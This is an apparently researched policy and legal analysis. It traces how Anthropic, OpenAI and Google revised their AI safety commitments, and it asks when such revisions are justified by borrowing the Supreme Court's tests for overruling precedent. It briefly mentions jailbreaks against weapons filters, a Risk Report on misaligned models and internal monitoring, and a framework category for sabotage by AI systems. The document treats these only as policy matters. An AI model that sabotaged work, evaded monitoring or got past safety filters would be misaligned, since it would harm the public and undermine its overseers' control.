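# When to Revise an AI Safety Commitment: Lessons from the Law of Precedent

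## What AI companies have promised and how the promises have changed

A safety commitment is a public statement by an AI developer or a government that it will take or avoid some action to reduce the risks of artificial intelligence. Companies have promised to test their models for dangerous abilities before release, protect them from theft, stay out of weapons work and, in a few cases, pause development until they could continue safely. Most of these promises are voluntary, and companies made them with poor information, since nobody in 2023 knew what a 2026 model could do or which safeguards would work.

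If a company can change a promise at will, other people have little reason to rely on it. But never changing the promise may do harm if the facts behind it turn out to be wrong. The company might spend its safety budget on a danger that never appeared, or keep following a rule that has started to make things worse. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each rewrote a prominent commitment between February 2025 and February 2026. Anthropic's rewrite is the easiest to follow because the company keeps its old versions online with a log of changes.

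### How a safety framework works

AI companies make their most detailed promises in safety frameworks, which are published documents on how a developer tests for dangerous capabilities and what it does when it finds them. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published the first one, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. Anthropic (2023) based the policy's structure on the US biosafety rules, which require stricter containment for more dangerous pathogens. The policy sorted AI systems into "AI Safety Levels", or ASLs. ASL-1 was for systems that plainly could not cause a catastrophe, such as a chess program. Anthropic put its own models of the time at ASL-2. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to act and spread on their own.

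The main part of such a document is the if-then commitment, a promise to apply a stated safeguard, or stop, if a model reaches a stated capability. The capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which the promise takes effect. To make such a promise, a developer has to decide beforehand what it would do if a dangerous ability arrived, but it doesn't have to predict whether or when one will.

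For example, version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) sets a threshold called CBRN-3, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model crosses it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it. Anthropic imagined attackers with funding and up to a year to spend but no special expertise, and compared what they could achieve with full access to the model to what they could achieve with only the online resources available in 2023.

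If a model crosses CBRN-3, two ASL-3 standards apply. Under the deployment standard, Anthropic has to make the model resistant to persistent attempts at misuse. That involves several layers of defence, attacks by its own testers to find weaknesses ("red-teaming"), and quick fixes for newly discovered ways round the safeguards ("jailbreaks"). The security standard protects the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who had them could remove the safeguards. Anthropic designed this standard to hold off criminal gangs, terrorist groups and corporate spies, but not state programmes that target the company specifically. Anthropic expected to need roughly 5 to 10 percent of its employees on security and related work.

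The procedure for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold matters as much as the threshold. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required a full assessment when a model was notably more capable than the last one fully assessed. Anthropic defined that as a fourfold rise in "effective compute" (a measure combining computing power with better algorithms) or six months of accumulated improvements in drawing out a model's abilities. Staff then wrote a report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of the policy, made the decision. If they could not show that the model was far enough below the threshold, they had to treat it as having crossed. In the post announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) reports that it switched on the ASL-3 safeguards for relevant models in May 2025, and that it applied the safeguards even when tests left it unsure about a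 threshold.

If a model needed safeguards that did not exist yet, Anthropic could use temporary measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some answers or handing one subject over to a weaker model. If no such measures would work, it would withdraw the model from use, or delete the weights if the problem was security. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until the security standard was in place. A promise to stop training or releasing models when the required safeguards are missing is called a pause commitment.

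### From voluntary pledges to legal duties

In July 2023, before the RSP, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to voluntary commitments at the White House, including security testing before release and protection for unreleased weights. OpenAI published its own safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. That same month, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a framework with thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds.

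By early 2026, twelve developers had a framework, counting Anthropic and the eleven others identified in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a comparison by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. Governments have also turned part of the practice into law. The main instruments are the EU's AI Act, with a Code of Practice from July 2025; California's SB 53, signed in September 2025; and New York's RAISE Act, which became law in December 2025. Anthropic meets these legal duties through a separate compliance document, so the RSP remains a voluntary policy that the company can amend.

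### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2025

The RSP included a pause commitment from its first version, in which Anthropic wrote that following the ASL scheme meant it would pause scaling (its word for increasing a model's capabilities) or hold back its next releases "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with the relevant level's requirements. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, described the pledge as "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the RSP.

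Version 1.0 also set out fairly exactly how a pause would happen. Anthropic would test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and also every three months. It designed the tests to trigger early, with a sixfold margin in effective compute, so that training could safely continue during testing. If a model triggered a test and the next level's containment measures were not ready, training would stop while staff analysed the risk. If they found that the test had been too cautious, they would write a better one and update the policy before resuming training. If the model was close to the next level, training would not resume until Anthropic had defined that level and put its containment measures in place. If a model had already reached the next level, the company would lock down the weights at once and consider whether to delete them. Anthropic also promised to manage its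 finances so that it could afford a pause.

The 2023 text also had an escape clause, a term saying when the maker of a commitment may depart from it. Anthropic said it could envisage substantially loosening its commitments in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. It would do so only in consultation with governments, and would make its case publicly as far as possible. For ordinary revisions, the board of directors had to approve each change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a role in the company's governance, and Anthropic had to add the change to the published document before acting on it. Anthropic expected most updates to be small.

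The first large revision came on 15 October 2024. Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) still opens by describing the RSP as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable, but many of its mechanisms changed. "ASL" now referred to sets of safeguards instead of models. A model's ability to copy itself and gather resources, which had automatically triggered stricter safeguards, now triggered more testing. Anthropic added a threshold for models that can speed up AI research. It replaced its fixed list of tests with a requirement to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. It also lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six, arguing that the shorter interval had forced teams to run frequent tests instead of better ones. It dropped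 the sixfold margin because the science of testing was not yet advanced enough to determine how large such a margin should be. Williams and Freund also trace a broader escape clause about competitors to this version.

Along with the new text, Anthropic published a review of how well it had kept the old one and reported a few lapses. One round of evaluations had finished three days late, some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and the tests in one domain had not been explicitly designed to establish the sixfold margin. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and concluded that it needed more flexible policies and better tracking of its compliance.

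Two smaller revisions followed in 2025. In version 2.1, of 31 March, Anthropic added a weapons threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme, and split its threshold for AI research in two. It also dropped its 2023 promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. It said that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels, and promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Version 2.2, of 14 May, narrowed the threats covered by the ASL-3 security standard. The standard, which had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, now excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider a state had compromised. Anthropic argued that the danger at CBRN-3 came from many people having access to an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was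 more likely to cause this than theft by one of the few employees capable of it.

### The rewrite of February 2026

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026, and Anthropic described it as a comprehensive rewrite. Under the old pause commitment, the company would stop if its own safeguards were not ready, except in the situations covered by the escape clause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains no such general promise. Instead, it has a table with two kinds of entry for each capability threshold. One column lists the company's own plans, which it expects to carry out whatever other developers do. The other lists the safeguards it thinks the whole industry would need to keep catastrophic risk reliably low. Anthropic wrote of the industry safeguards that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

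Anthropic's promise to pause is now narrower. It will delay development and deployment as needed in two cases. The first is if it has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will. The second is if all the competitors at that level can make strong arguments that their own risks are contained. Williams and Freund note that Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, has called the move away from an implied promise to pause alone its biggest change. They also record a dispute over how strong the earlier promise had been.

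Anthropic's stated reason was a collective action problem. The risk to the world depends on what every developer does, so if one stops to build safeguards while the others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of development, and the one that stopped loses its chance to do safety research on the strongest models. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. In the accompanying post, it said the old structure had become hard to keep because its tests often could not establish whether a model had passed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and some of the safeguards for higher levels looked very hard for one company to build alone. It had considered defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that compliance would be easy, but decided that this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

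The safeguards already in operation stayed. Williams and Freund, who went through the old and new texts side by side, found that Anthropic had not lowered any existing protection, and that the changes bear on what it would do for more capable models later. The main differences, apart from the pause, are these:

| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Help for people with basic training to make chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | Anthropic keeps ASL-3 safeguards or better, whatever others do |
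| Theft of weights by states | A requirement for ASL-4 security at the highest AI research threshold, and an expected one at the higher weapons threshold | A recommendation to the industry, at roughly level 4 on the five-level scale of the research organisation RAND |
| AI that automates AI research | Two thresholds; from the lower one, Anthropic must argue that it has reduced the risks of misaligned models to acceptable levels | One threshold, near the old higher one; the comparable argument is a recommendation to the industry |
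| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Part of the weapons thresholds | Absent |
| Cyberattacks | Under assessment, with no threshold | Absent |
| Sabotage by AI systems with wide access | No category of its own | New category; Anthropic reports on capabilities, monitoring and risk |

### What version 3.0 added

Anthropic coupled these changes with new duties to publish. The most substantial is the Risk Report, due every three to six months, which covers all publicly available models and any internal models that could pose significant further risks. Developers already publish "system cards" that describe a new model's abilities and test results. In a Risk Report, Anthropic must also explain how those abilities, the ways they might cause harm and the safeguards fit together, how much risk remains, and why it believes the benefits justify that risk. It must acknowledge a significant risk even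 where it thinks its own models add little to the danger from other developers' models. If the claim that they add little is a major reason for going ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can approve it.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a part on misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their makers did not intend. This part sets out its argument in eight numbered claims. It also includes a list of limitations, Claude's assessment of the argument, and an appendix on how the company monitors its internal use of the models. The report's introduction has a section on changes to the RSP since the previous report.

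Version 3.0 requires an outside party to review the report if it covers a "highly capable" model, one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into a single year, and if the public version leaves out so much that a reader could not meaningfully judge whether to agree with its conclusions. The company's officers, its board or the trust decide whether the public version leaves out that much. The reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. They see a version with almost nothing removed, have 30 days to comment, and publish their findings, including any disagreements. When it released version 3.0, Anthropic said that its models did not yet require such a review and that it was running pilots.

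The Frontier Safety Roadmap, also new, is a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic says it will publicly grade its progress towards these goals, but that they are not hard commitments. It may change them, though it promises to "strive to avoid" lowering a goal simply because it failed to reach it. One of the first goals concerned jailbreaks, which Anthropic pays outsiders to find through a "bug bounty" programme. By 1 January 2027, it wanted to have an internal method at least as good as all those outsiders combined at getting past its filters for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company built an automated system, compared it with bounties that ran from April to September 2026, and completed the goal on 6 October.

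### Later versions, to 3.4

Four revisions followed within five months. Version 3.1, of 2 April 2026, addressed two points that readers had found unclear. First, Anthropic added that it remained free to pause development or release in circumstances beyond those it had listed. Second, it clarified the threshold for automated AI research. "Two years of progress in one" could mean that researchers become twice as productive or that AI capabilities as a whole improve twice as fast, and Anthropic said that it meant the latter. The two can differ greatly, since doubling researchers' productivity doesn't necessarily double the rate at which capabilities improve.

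Version 3.2, of 29 April, gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to ask for an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. In version 3.3, of 26 May, Anthropic rewrote the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The new threshold is whether a model could stand in for the experts, perhaps a few hundred worldwide, whose scarce knowledge is the main barrier to making such weapons.

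Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, a model crosses the automated research threshold if the company's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress runs at double its normal rate for reasons that plausibly have much to do with automation. In the policy's example of doubling, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and their algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 9. Twice that rate fits two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81. The threshold does not count as crossed if AI tools make research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be but overall progress is steady or slowing because of other obstacles.

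The same revision changed who sees the full Risk Reports. Under version 3.0, all staff with regular clearance were to receive the unredacted text. Under version 3.4, at least 200 employees receive it, and the rest see a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic explained that some details were sensitive enough that fewer people should see them as the company grew. It also committed to disclosing each redaction in the public version.

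On 2 December 2026 Anthropic still listed 3.4 as the current version of its policy. In that version, Anthropic wrote that it would "strongly consider pausing" even in cases outside its listed commitments. In practice, it did pause the general release of new advanced models at the end of November, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), still called a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

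### OpenAI's framework and Google's weapons pledge

On 15 April 2025, OpenAI replaced the December 2023 version of its Preparedness Framework. Under the old version, it scored models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, the ability to act autonomously, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It would release a model only if it scored medium or lower with safeguards in place, and would not further develop a model that still scored critical.

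The 2025 version has two levels, high and critical. A model that reaches the high level needs safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm before OpenAI releases it, and one that reaches the critical level also needs them during development. OpenAI also changed which risks it tracks, keeping biological and chemical weapons and cybersecurity and adding AI self-improvement. To be tracked, a risk of harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, new in kind, and either sudden or irreparable. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and said it would address that risk through its rules for how models behave and how customers may use them. It moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list of subjects for further research, along with several kinds of autonomous behaviour. It also added reports on safeguards, to accompany the existing reports on capabilities, and a clause on what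 it may do if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protection.

Google's pledge was older and set no capability threshold. It ruled out certain applications of AI, however capable or safe the system might be. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a contract under which the company's AI helped the US Department of Defense to analyse drone footage. In June of that year Google published a set of AI principles that listed the applications it would not pursue. These were weapons and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people, surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, technologies likely to cause overall harm, and technologies whose purpose conflicts with international law and human rights.

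On 4 February 2025 Google published new principles without the list. In its place the company promised human oversight, testing, and work in line with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. In a blog post, James Manyika, a senior vice-president, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, explained the change by pointing to how widespread AI had become since 2018 and to a global competition for leadership in it. They also argued that democracies should lead AI development, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that, among other things, supports national security.

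### Why courts are a useful guide

Courts have faced the same difficulty for much longer. A precedent is an earlier decision that later courts follow in similar cases. People rely on precedents when they sign contracts and plan their affairs, but some precedents turn out to be wrong. Judges presume that they should follow their past decisions, a principle called stare decisis, and over the years they have worked out what can outweigh that presumption. They ask whether the facts have changed, whether anyone can apply the rule consistently, and who would be harmed by a change because they had relied on the rule. Both the majority and the dissenting judges publish their reasons. These questions about when to overrule a precedent apply naturally to AI commitments. When Anthropic defended version 3.0, it pointed to changed circumstances and to safeguards that one company could not put in place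 alone, much as a lawyer would when asking a court to overrule a precedent. The comparison is imperfect because a company that revises its own promise is judging its own case and has a financial stake in the result. That may be the best reason to settle the questions beforehand, so that employees, customers and regulators can put them to the company themselves.

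## How courts decide whether to overrule a precedent

Stare decisis makes a difference only when a judge thinks the earlier decision was wrong, because a judge who agrees with a precedent would reach the same result without it. So anyone who defends the principle has to explain why a court should knowingly repeat a mistake.

Courts stand by precedent partly because it makes the law predictable. People can plan around a bad rule if they expect it to last, as a firm that dislikes a tax can still work it into its prices. Two people with the same claim also ought to get the same answer, even if they come to court ten years apart. Finally, following precedent restrains judges. If the law changed whenever a new justice arrived, people would be living under the preferences of whoever was on the bench. Justice Sonia Sotomayor made this last point in her dissent from the Supreme Court's *Trump v.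 Slaughter* (2026), quoting an older opinion in which the Court wrote that precedent keeps decisions "founded in the law rather than in the proclivities of individuals". She accepted, quoting another phrase, that this usually means "sticking to some wrong decisions".

Justice Louis Brandeis gave the best-known version of the argument in his dissent in the Supreme Court case *Burnet v. Coronado Oil & Gas Co.* (1932). In most matters, he wrote, it is more important that a rule "be settled than that it be settled right". He thought this was commonly true even when the error was serious, provided a legislature could correct it. Congress can hardly ever correct a constitutional mistake, however, and Brandeis said this was why the Court had often overruled itself on the Constitution. In those cases, he argued, judges have to learn by trial and error, as scientists do.

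### The lists of factors

The US Supreme Court has never adopted a single test for overruling a precedent. Over the past few decades, its justices have written several overlapping but different lists of factors to consider.

In *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), the Court considered whether to overrule *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 decision that recognised a constitutional right to abortion. The three justices who wrote the controlling opinion kept the central part of *Roe*. They based this on four questions, all of which a judge can answer without deciding whether *Roe* was right. They asked whether the rule had proved unworkable, whether people had relied on it in a way that would make its loss a special hardship, whether later decisions had left it a remnant of an abandoned doctrine, and whether the facts had changed, or come to look so different, that the rule had lost its justification.

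In *Janus v. AFSCME* (2018), the Supreme Court overruled a 1977 decision that had let states charge fees to public employees who did not join their union. Justice Samuel Alito's majority opinion listed the quality of the old decision's reasoning as the first factor to consider, followed by workability, consistency with related decisions, developments since the decision, and reliance.

Two years later, in *Ramos v. Louisiana* (2020), the Court considered whether state juries must be unanimous to convict. Justice Brett Kavanaugh complained in a separate opinion that the Court had no consistent method for combining its factors. He grouped them into three questions: whether the precedent was not just wrong but egregiously wrong, whether it had done significant harm to the law or in the real world, and whether overruling it would unduly harm people who had reasonably relied on it.

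The Supreme Court then overruled both *Roe* and *Casey* in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022). Alito, again writing for the majority, weighed the nature of the two decisions' error, the quality of their reasoning, the workability of their rules, their effect on other areas of law, and how much people had relied on them.

The Court used two different lists of factors on consecutive days in June 2026. On 29 June, in *Slaughter*, Chief Justice John Roberts took four factors from a 2019 case about property rights. On 30 June, in *National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission*, Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, applied his own three considerations from *Ramos*.

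| Factor | *Casey* (1992) | *Janus* (2018) | Kavanaugh in *Ramos* (2020) | *Dobbs* (2022) | *Slaughter* (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong the precedent was | No | No | First question | Yes | No |
| Quality of its reasoning | No | Yes | Part of the first question | Yes | Yes |
| Workability | Yes | Yes | Part of the first two questions | Yes | Yes |
| Fit with other law | Yes | Yes | Part of the first two questions | Yes, as its effect on other areas | Yes |
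| Changed facts | Yes | Yes | Part of the first question | No | No |
| Harm outside the courts | No | No | Second question | No | No |
| Reliance | Yes | Yes | Third question | Yes | Yes |

Reliance, workability and fit with other law appear in every column. The biggest addition since 1992 is how bad the old decision was, a factor the justices added deliberately. In *Dobbs*, the Supreme Court criticised *Casey* for skipping over whether the Constitution confers a right to abortion, and held that proper use of stare decisis requires judges to assess how strong the grounds for *Roe* had been.

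Courts have some reason to consider how wrong a precedent is. A court that never looked at the merits would have to treat a minor error and a disgraceful ruling alike. Howe notes in *Overturning precedent on the Roberts court* that Alito compared *Roe* to *Plessy v. Ferguson*, the decision that allowed racial segregation, and almost nobody now thinks the Court should have kept *Plessy* for the sake of stability. But once the size of the error counts as a reason to overrule, a judge's disagreement with the precedent counts twice, first as a reason to consider overruling it and then as a reason to do so.

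Changed facts have become less prominent in the lists of factors. *Casey* treated them as a separate factor and *Janus* included them under developments since the decision, but the lists in *Dobbs* and *Slaughter* leave them out. This would be a strange omission for AI commitments, because a change in the facts is the reason a company is most likely to give for revising one, and often the best reason. *Casey* is the better model here. The Court had to decide whether something had happened since the first decision, and the same question should be asked of a company that made a promise in 2023 and wants to drop it in 2026.

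### Why the presumption is stronger for statutes

Justices often say that a court needs a "special justification" to overrule a precedent. In *Kimble v. Marvel Entertainment* (2015), Justice Elena Kagan explained that this means a reason beyond the belief that the earlier court got the case wrong. Stephen Kimble had sold Marvel his patent on a Spider-Man toy in return for royalties with no end date, but under a 1964 precedent, nobody could charge royalties after a patent expired. Critics argued that this rule rested on an economic mistake. The majority did not try very hard to show otherwise, but it kept the rule because the precedent interpreted the patent statute. Critics could therefore ask Congress to change the rule, and Congress had left it alone for half a century.

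Under Brandeis's condition, the court should usually leave a mistake to the legislature if the legislature can fix it. If the mistake concerns the constitution, the only remedy besides overruling is an amendment, and Alito observed in *Dobbs* that the US constitution is "notoriously hard to amend". Kavanaugh repeated in the campaign-finance case that stare decisis is "at its weakest" when the Court interprets the constitution. The odd result is that the Court protects rules like the one on toy royalties more firmly than rules on abortion or the powers of the president, on which far more people depend.

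From 1898 the House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, treated its own past decisions as strictly binding, so only Parliament could undo an error. In a Practice Statement in July 1966, the Lords said they would treat earlier decisions as normally binding but would depart from one "when it appears right to do so". They gave two cautions rather than a list of factors. They would bear in mind the danger of upsetting contracts, property settlements and tax arrangements that people had already made under the old law, and the special need for certainty in criminal law.

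The wording of that test puts almost no limit on judges. Yet the Lords used the power sparingly over the next four decades, which suggests that habit and professional culture restrain judges at least as much as the wording of a test does. AI companies have been making safety commitments for only a few years and have no such habit, so the wording of their tests for revising those commitments matters more.

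### Whether the factors restrain anyone

Critics of the American approach say a judge can use it to reach any result. The US Congressional Research Service makes the milder criticism that the Court's overrulings are hard to predict, partly because the Court has never given a complete list of its factors or said how it weighs them.

*Slaughter* is a good test of the complaint because both sides considered much the same factors. The precedent was *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), which let Congress protect the heads of some agencies from dismissal by the president. Roberts found that every factor weighed against it. In his view, its reasoning was confused, later cases had left little of it in force, lower courts disagreed about which agencies it covered, and Congress had relied on it only to take power that belonged to the president. Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, thought every factor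 the Court usually considers favored keeping the precedent. They disagreed even about whether reliance was a reason to keep it. Sotomayor cited the dozens of agencies that Congress had built on the 1935 ruling. Roberts replied that the American people rely on being able to hold a president responsible for the government, and he counted that as a reason to overrule.

A court can also create the conditions it later cites as grounds for overruling. Kavanaugh compared the campaign-finance precedent, from 2001, to a stool that had lost all three of its legs, but the Court's own later decisions had removed them. Howe describes something similar in *Loper Bright* (2024), which overruled a 40-year-old doctrine on deferring to government agencies. Roberts argued that the Court's "constant tinkering" with the doctrine had left nobody able to rely on it. In *Janus*, Alito counted it against the unions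 that they had known for some time the precedent might be overruled. A company could do the same with a promise by weakening it a little in each version and then pointing out that little was left to keep.

In their *Dobbs* dissent, Stephen Breyer, Sotomayor and Kagan argued that nothing in the law or the facts had undermined *Roe* and *Casey* since 1992. They accused the majority of overruling the two cases only because the Court's membership had changed. Justice Clarence Thomas had objected to balancing factors at all in *Gamble v. United States* (2019), arguing that it gives judges arbitrary discretion and lets them keep a mistaken decision they like. He would have the Court correct any demonstrably erroneous decision, meaning one that no permissible reading of the legal text supports, regardless of the other factors.

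The voting record gives the critics some support. A contributor to Harvard Law School's *Evaluating Supreme Court's 2025-26 term* complains that in the recent overrulings the same six justices nearly always outvote the same three. Both of the June 2026 decisions split that way. This doesn't prove the factors are useless, since justices who share a view of the constitution may honestly agree about which precedents are badly reasoned. But if the factors mostly determined the outcomes, one would expect justices to vote with the other group more often.

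Requiring courts to go through the factors can be worthwhile even if the factors seldom dictate the answer. The majority has to say publicly what it thinks about reliance and workability, and the dissenters can reply on each point. A judge who cannot write a plausible paragraph on one of the factors is at least warned that the decision may be mistaken. Precedent also seems to have changed votes in some cases. At least some of the justices who wrote *Casey* had doubts about *Roe* but kept its core. In 2020 Roberts voted to strike down a Louisiana abortion law because of a four-year-old precedent, although he had dissented in the earlier case and said he still thought it was wrongly decided.

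Overrulings are also rare. Hennen (2026), in *How often does the Supreme Court overturn its own decisions?*, found that 21 of the 1,471 cases the Court decided in its 2005 to 2024 terms overturned an older ruling. That is 1.4 percent, compared with 2.1 percent in the 1965 to 1984 terms. But most cases give the Court no occasion to overrule anything, so we can learn little from these figures about what happens when a precedent is challenged.

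Fritze, in *The Supreme Court keeps overturning precedent. It swears that it's not*, cites a study by the political scientist Lee Epstein of 558 cases from 2005 to 2013 in which advocates targeted a precedent. The Court explicitly overturned precedent in only 4 percent of them but departed from it in about 28 percent. Some lawyers call departures without an explicit overruling "stealth overrulings", and critics of *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026) say it was one. The majority required voters who challenge an electoral map as racially discriminatory to show a strong inference that lawmakers meant to discriminate, an argument the Court had largely rejected three years before. Alito wrote that the Court had not overruled the earlier case, but Kagan wrote in dissent that it had overturned its precedents without any good reason.

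Even a careful count of overruled precedents involves some judgement. The Constitution Annotated's *Supreme Court Decisions Overruled by Subsequent Decision* (2014), an official list, warns that readers must sometimes deduce an overruling from related cases, and that opinions on this can differ. *Humphrey's Executor* shows how long a precedent's status can stay uncertain. In the 2024-25 term, more than a year before *Slaughter*, the Court's emergency order in *Trump v. Wilcox* let the president's dismissal of two labour officials stand. The law firm Weil took the order as a sign that the precedent would probably soon be overruled. During that year the precedent remained formally good law, even though the president could ignore it.

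The factors seem to constrain open overrulings somewhat and quiet ones very little. Steve Vladeck, a law professor whom Fritze quotes, says that if only lawyers can tell how much of a precedent is left after a quiet overruling, it becomes much harder to argue that Congress, the Court or anyone else should respond. A set of questions for AI companies would have the same gap if it covered only changes that a company announced as changes.

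### How far the comparison with AI companies holds

Judges wrote these tests for courts. Applying them to AI companies is this report's own analogy and has no legal authority. Courts and companies also differ greatly, and some of the differences are reasons to make commitments harder to revise than precedents, while others are reasons to make them easier to revise.

A company can gain financially from revising its own safety commitment. Supreme Court justices may have strong political views, but they don't earn more when they overrule a precedent. Anthropic wrote the RSP, interprets its terms, tests its own models against it, and sells the models that a strict reading might hold back. Its reasons for a revision may be good, but outsiders should expect it to offer plausible reasons whether or not the revision is justified. The presumption against revision should therefore be stronger than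 the one courts use, at least for changes that save the company money or time.

A court also has to wait until someone brings a case, and normally a party who wants to keep the precedent pays lawyers to defend it. When the US government stopped defending the campaign-finance limits, the Supreme Court appointed a lawyer, Roman Martinez, to argue for them. A company can amend its policy at any time. Anthropic's 2023 rules for amending the RSP required the board's approval but did not make anyone responsible for defending the old text. This is another reason to be stricter with companies than with courts, although a company could remove much of the difference by assigning someone to argue for the existing policy.

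"Wrong" also means something different in the two settings. A precedent is wrong if the court misread the constitution or a statute. Thomas's argument in *Gamble* depends on this, since he thinks judges owe their loyalty to the text and not to earlier judges' mistakes about it. A company's voluntary promise can be unwise or rest on a false prediction, but it isn't an interpretation of a higher text that the company could have misread. People make promises partly to bind themselves even if they later prefer to do something else. So "we now think this was a mistake" should carry less weight from a company than from a court, and the company should have to point to something it has learned since.

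A voluntary commitment is also more fragile than a precedent. After the Court overrules a precedent, people must still obey the law as it now stands, but when a company drops a voluntary commitment, there may be no rule left unless a statute covers the same ground. The commitment was valuable only because people expected the company to keep it when doing so became difficult.

The best argument against a strong presumption in favor of keeping AI safety commitments is that AI changes quickly. *Humphrey's Executor* lasted 91 years, *Roe* 49, and the campaign-finance precedent 25. Anthropic's original pause commitment lasted about 29 months, and the company has replaced its models several times since it wrote the first RSP. A court may do little extra damage by waiting ten years to correct a rule, but a test for dangerous capabilities can be obsolete within a year. The first RSP included a sixfold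 safety margin that the science of testing could not support, and keeping it for decades out of respect for the text would have been silly. The presumption should be weak for technical details of this kind.

The speed of technical change is a less convincing excuse for changing the main promise, because "We will stop if we can't make this safe" doesn't go out of date when testing methods improve. Frequent revision also leaves little time to find out whether a rule works. A company that revises its commitments often enough could even borrow Roberts's argument from *Loper Bright* and say that nobody should have relied on a document that changed so often.

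Brandeis's reasoning also favours the companies. He wanted courts to leave a mistake alone if someone else could correct it. A legislature can add a stricter duty if a safety commitment is too weak, as California and the European Union have begun to do, but nobody outside the company can relax a commitment that is too strict. In that respect a voluntary promise resembles a constitutional precedent more than a statutory one, because its author may be the only one able to correct it. But a company, unlike a court, can write down beforehand the conditions under which it may depart from its promise. If it did so and those conditions have not arisen, it has weak grounds for claiming that it had no other way to correct the promise.

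Unlike the Supreme Court when it keeps a burdensome precedent, an AI company that pauses alone may lose ground to less careful competitors, as Anthropic argued when it defended version 3.0. That can be a legitimate reason to revise a commitment, but a company can cite it at almost any time, and could have cited it when it made the commitment. Anthropic knew it had competitors in September 2023 and wrote an escape clause about reckless rivals into its first policy. Competition should count as a reason to revise only to the extent that it has turned out differently from what the company expected when it made the commitment.

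Finally, courts apply the same tests for overruling whether the new rule is stricter or looser than the old one, but for AI commitments that difference has to matter. A company that keeps an unnecessary safeguard for six months loses money and perhaps some of its lead, while one that drops a necessary safeguard might cause harm that no later revision can undo. It therefore makes sense to ask for a special justification when a company loosens a commitment and much less when it tightens one.

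Many revisions narrow some commitments and add others. In version 3.0 of its policy, for example, Anthropic narrowed its promise to pause and added regular Risk Reports. In *Casey*, the Court kept the central right that *Roe* had recognised and threw out the trimester system built around it, giving separate reasons for each. Applying that approach to version 3.0 would mean welcoming the Risk Reports and still asking Anthropic to justify the narrower promise separately, rather than judging the package as a whole.

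## Checking whether the facts have changed

A company that wants to drop a promise usually begins by arguing that the world has changed since it made the promise. Something nearly always has changed, so the argument is worth little without a way to tell which changes matter. American courts and international tribunals have both had to find one.

### How courts use changed facts

In *Planned Parenthood of Southeastern Pa. v. Casey* (1992), the U.S. Supreme Court justices who kept the core of *Roe* compared it with two lines of cases the Court had abandoned earlier in the century. One is named after *Lochner v. New York* (1905). For about three decades, the Court struck down laws protecting workers for interfering with freedom of contract. In 1923 it rejected a minimum wage for women, a decision it overruled in 1937. The old cases had assumed that a lightly regulated market would meet people's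 basic needs, and by then the Depression had convinced most of the country that it wouldn't.

The other line began with *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), in which the Court upheld segregated railway carriages and said that enforced separation marked Black people as inferior only if they chose to see it that way. By the time the Court ruled against segregated schools in *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), it was clear that segregation did brand people as inferior. The justices in *Casey* thought *Plessy* had been wrong from the start, but they still treated *Brown* as a response to changed facts because the country's understanding of the facts had changed. It makes sense to treat a changed understanding as a changed fact for AI commitments too, since a developer may learn only after release what a model could do all along.

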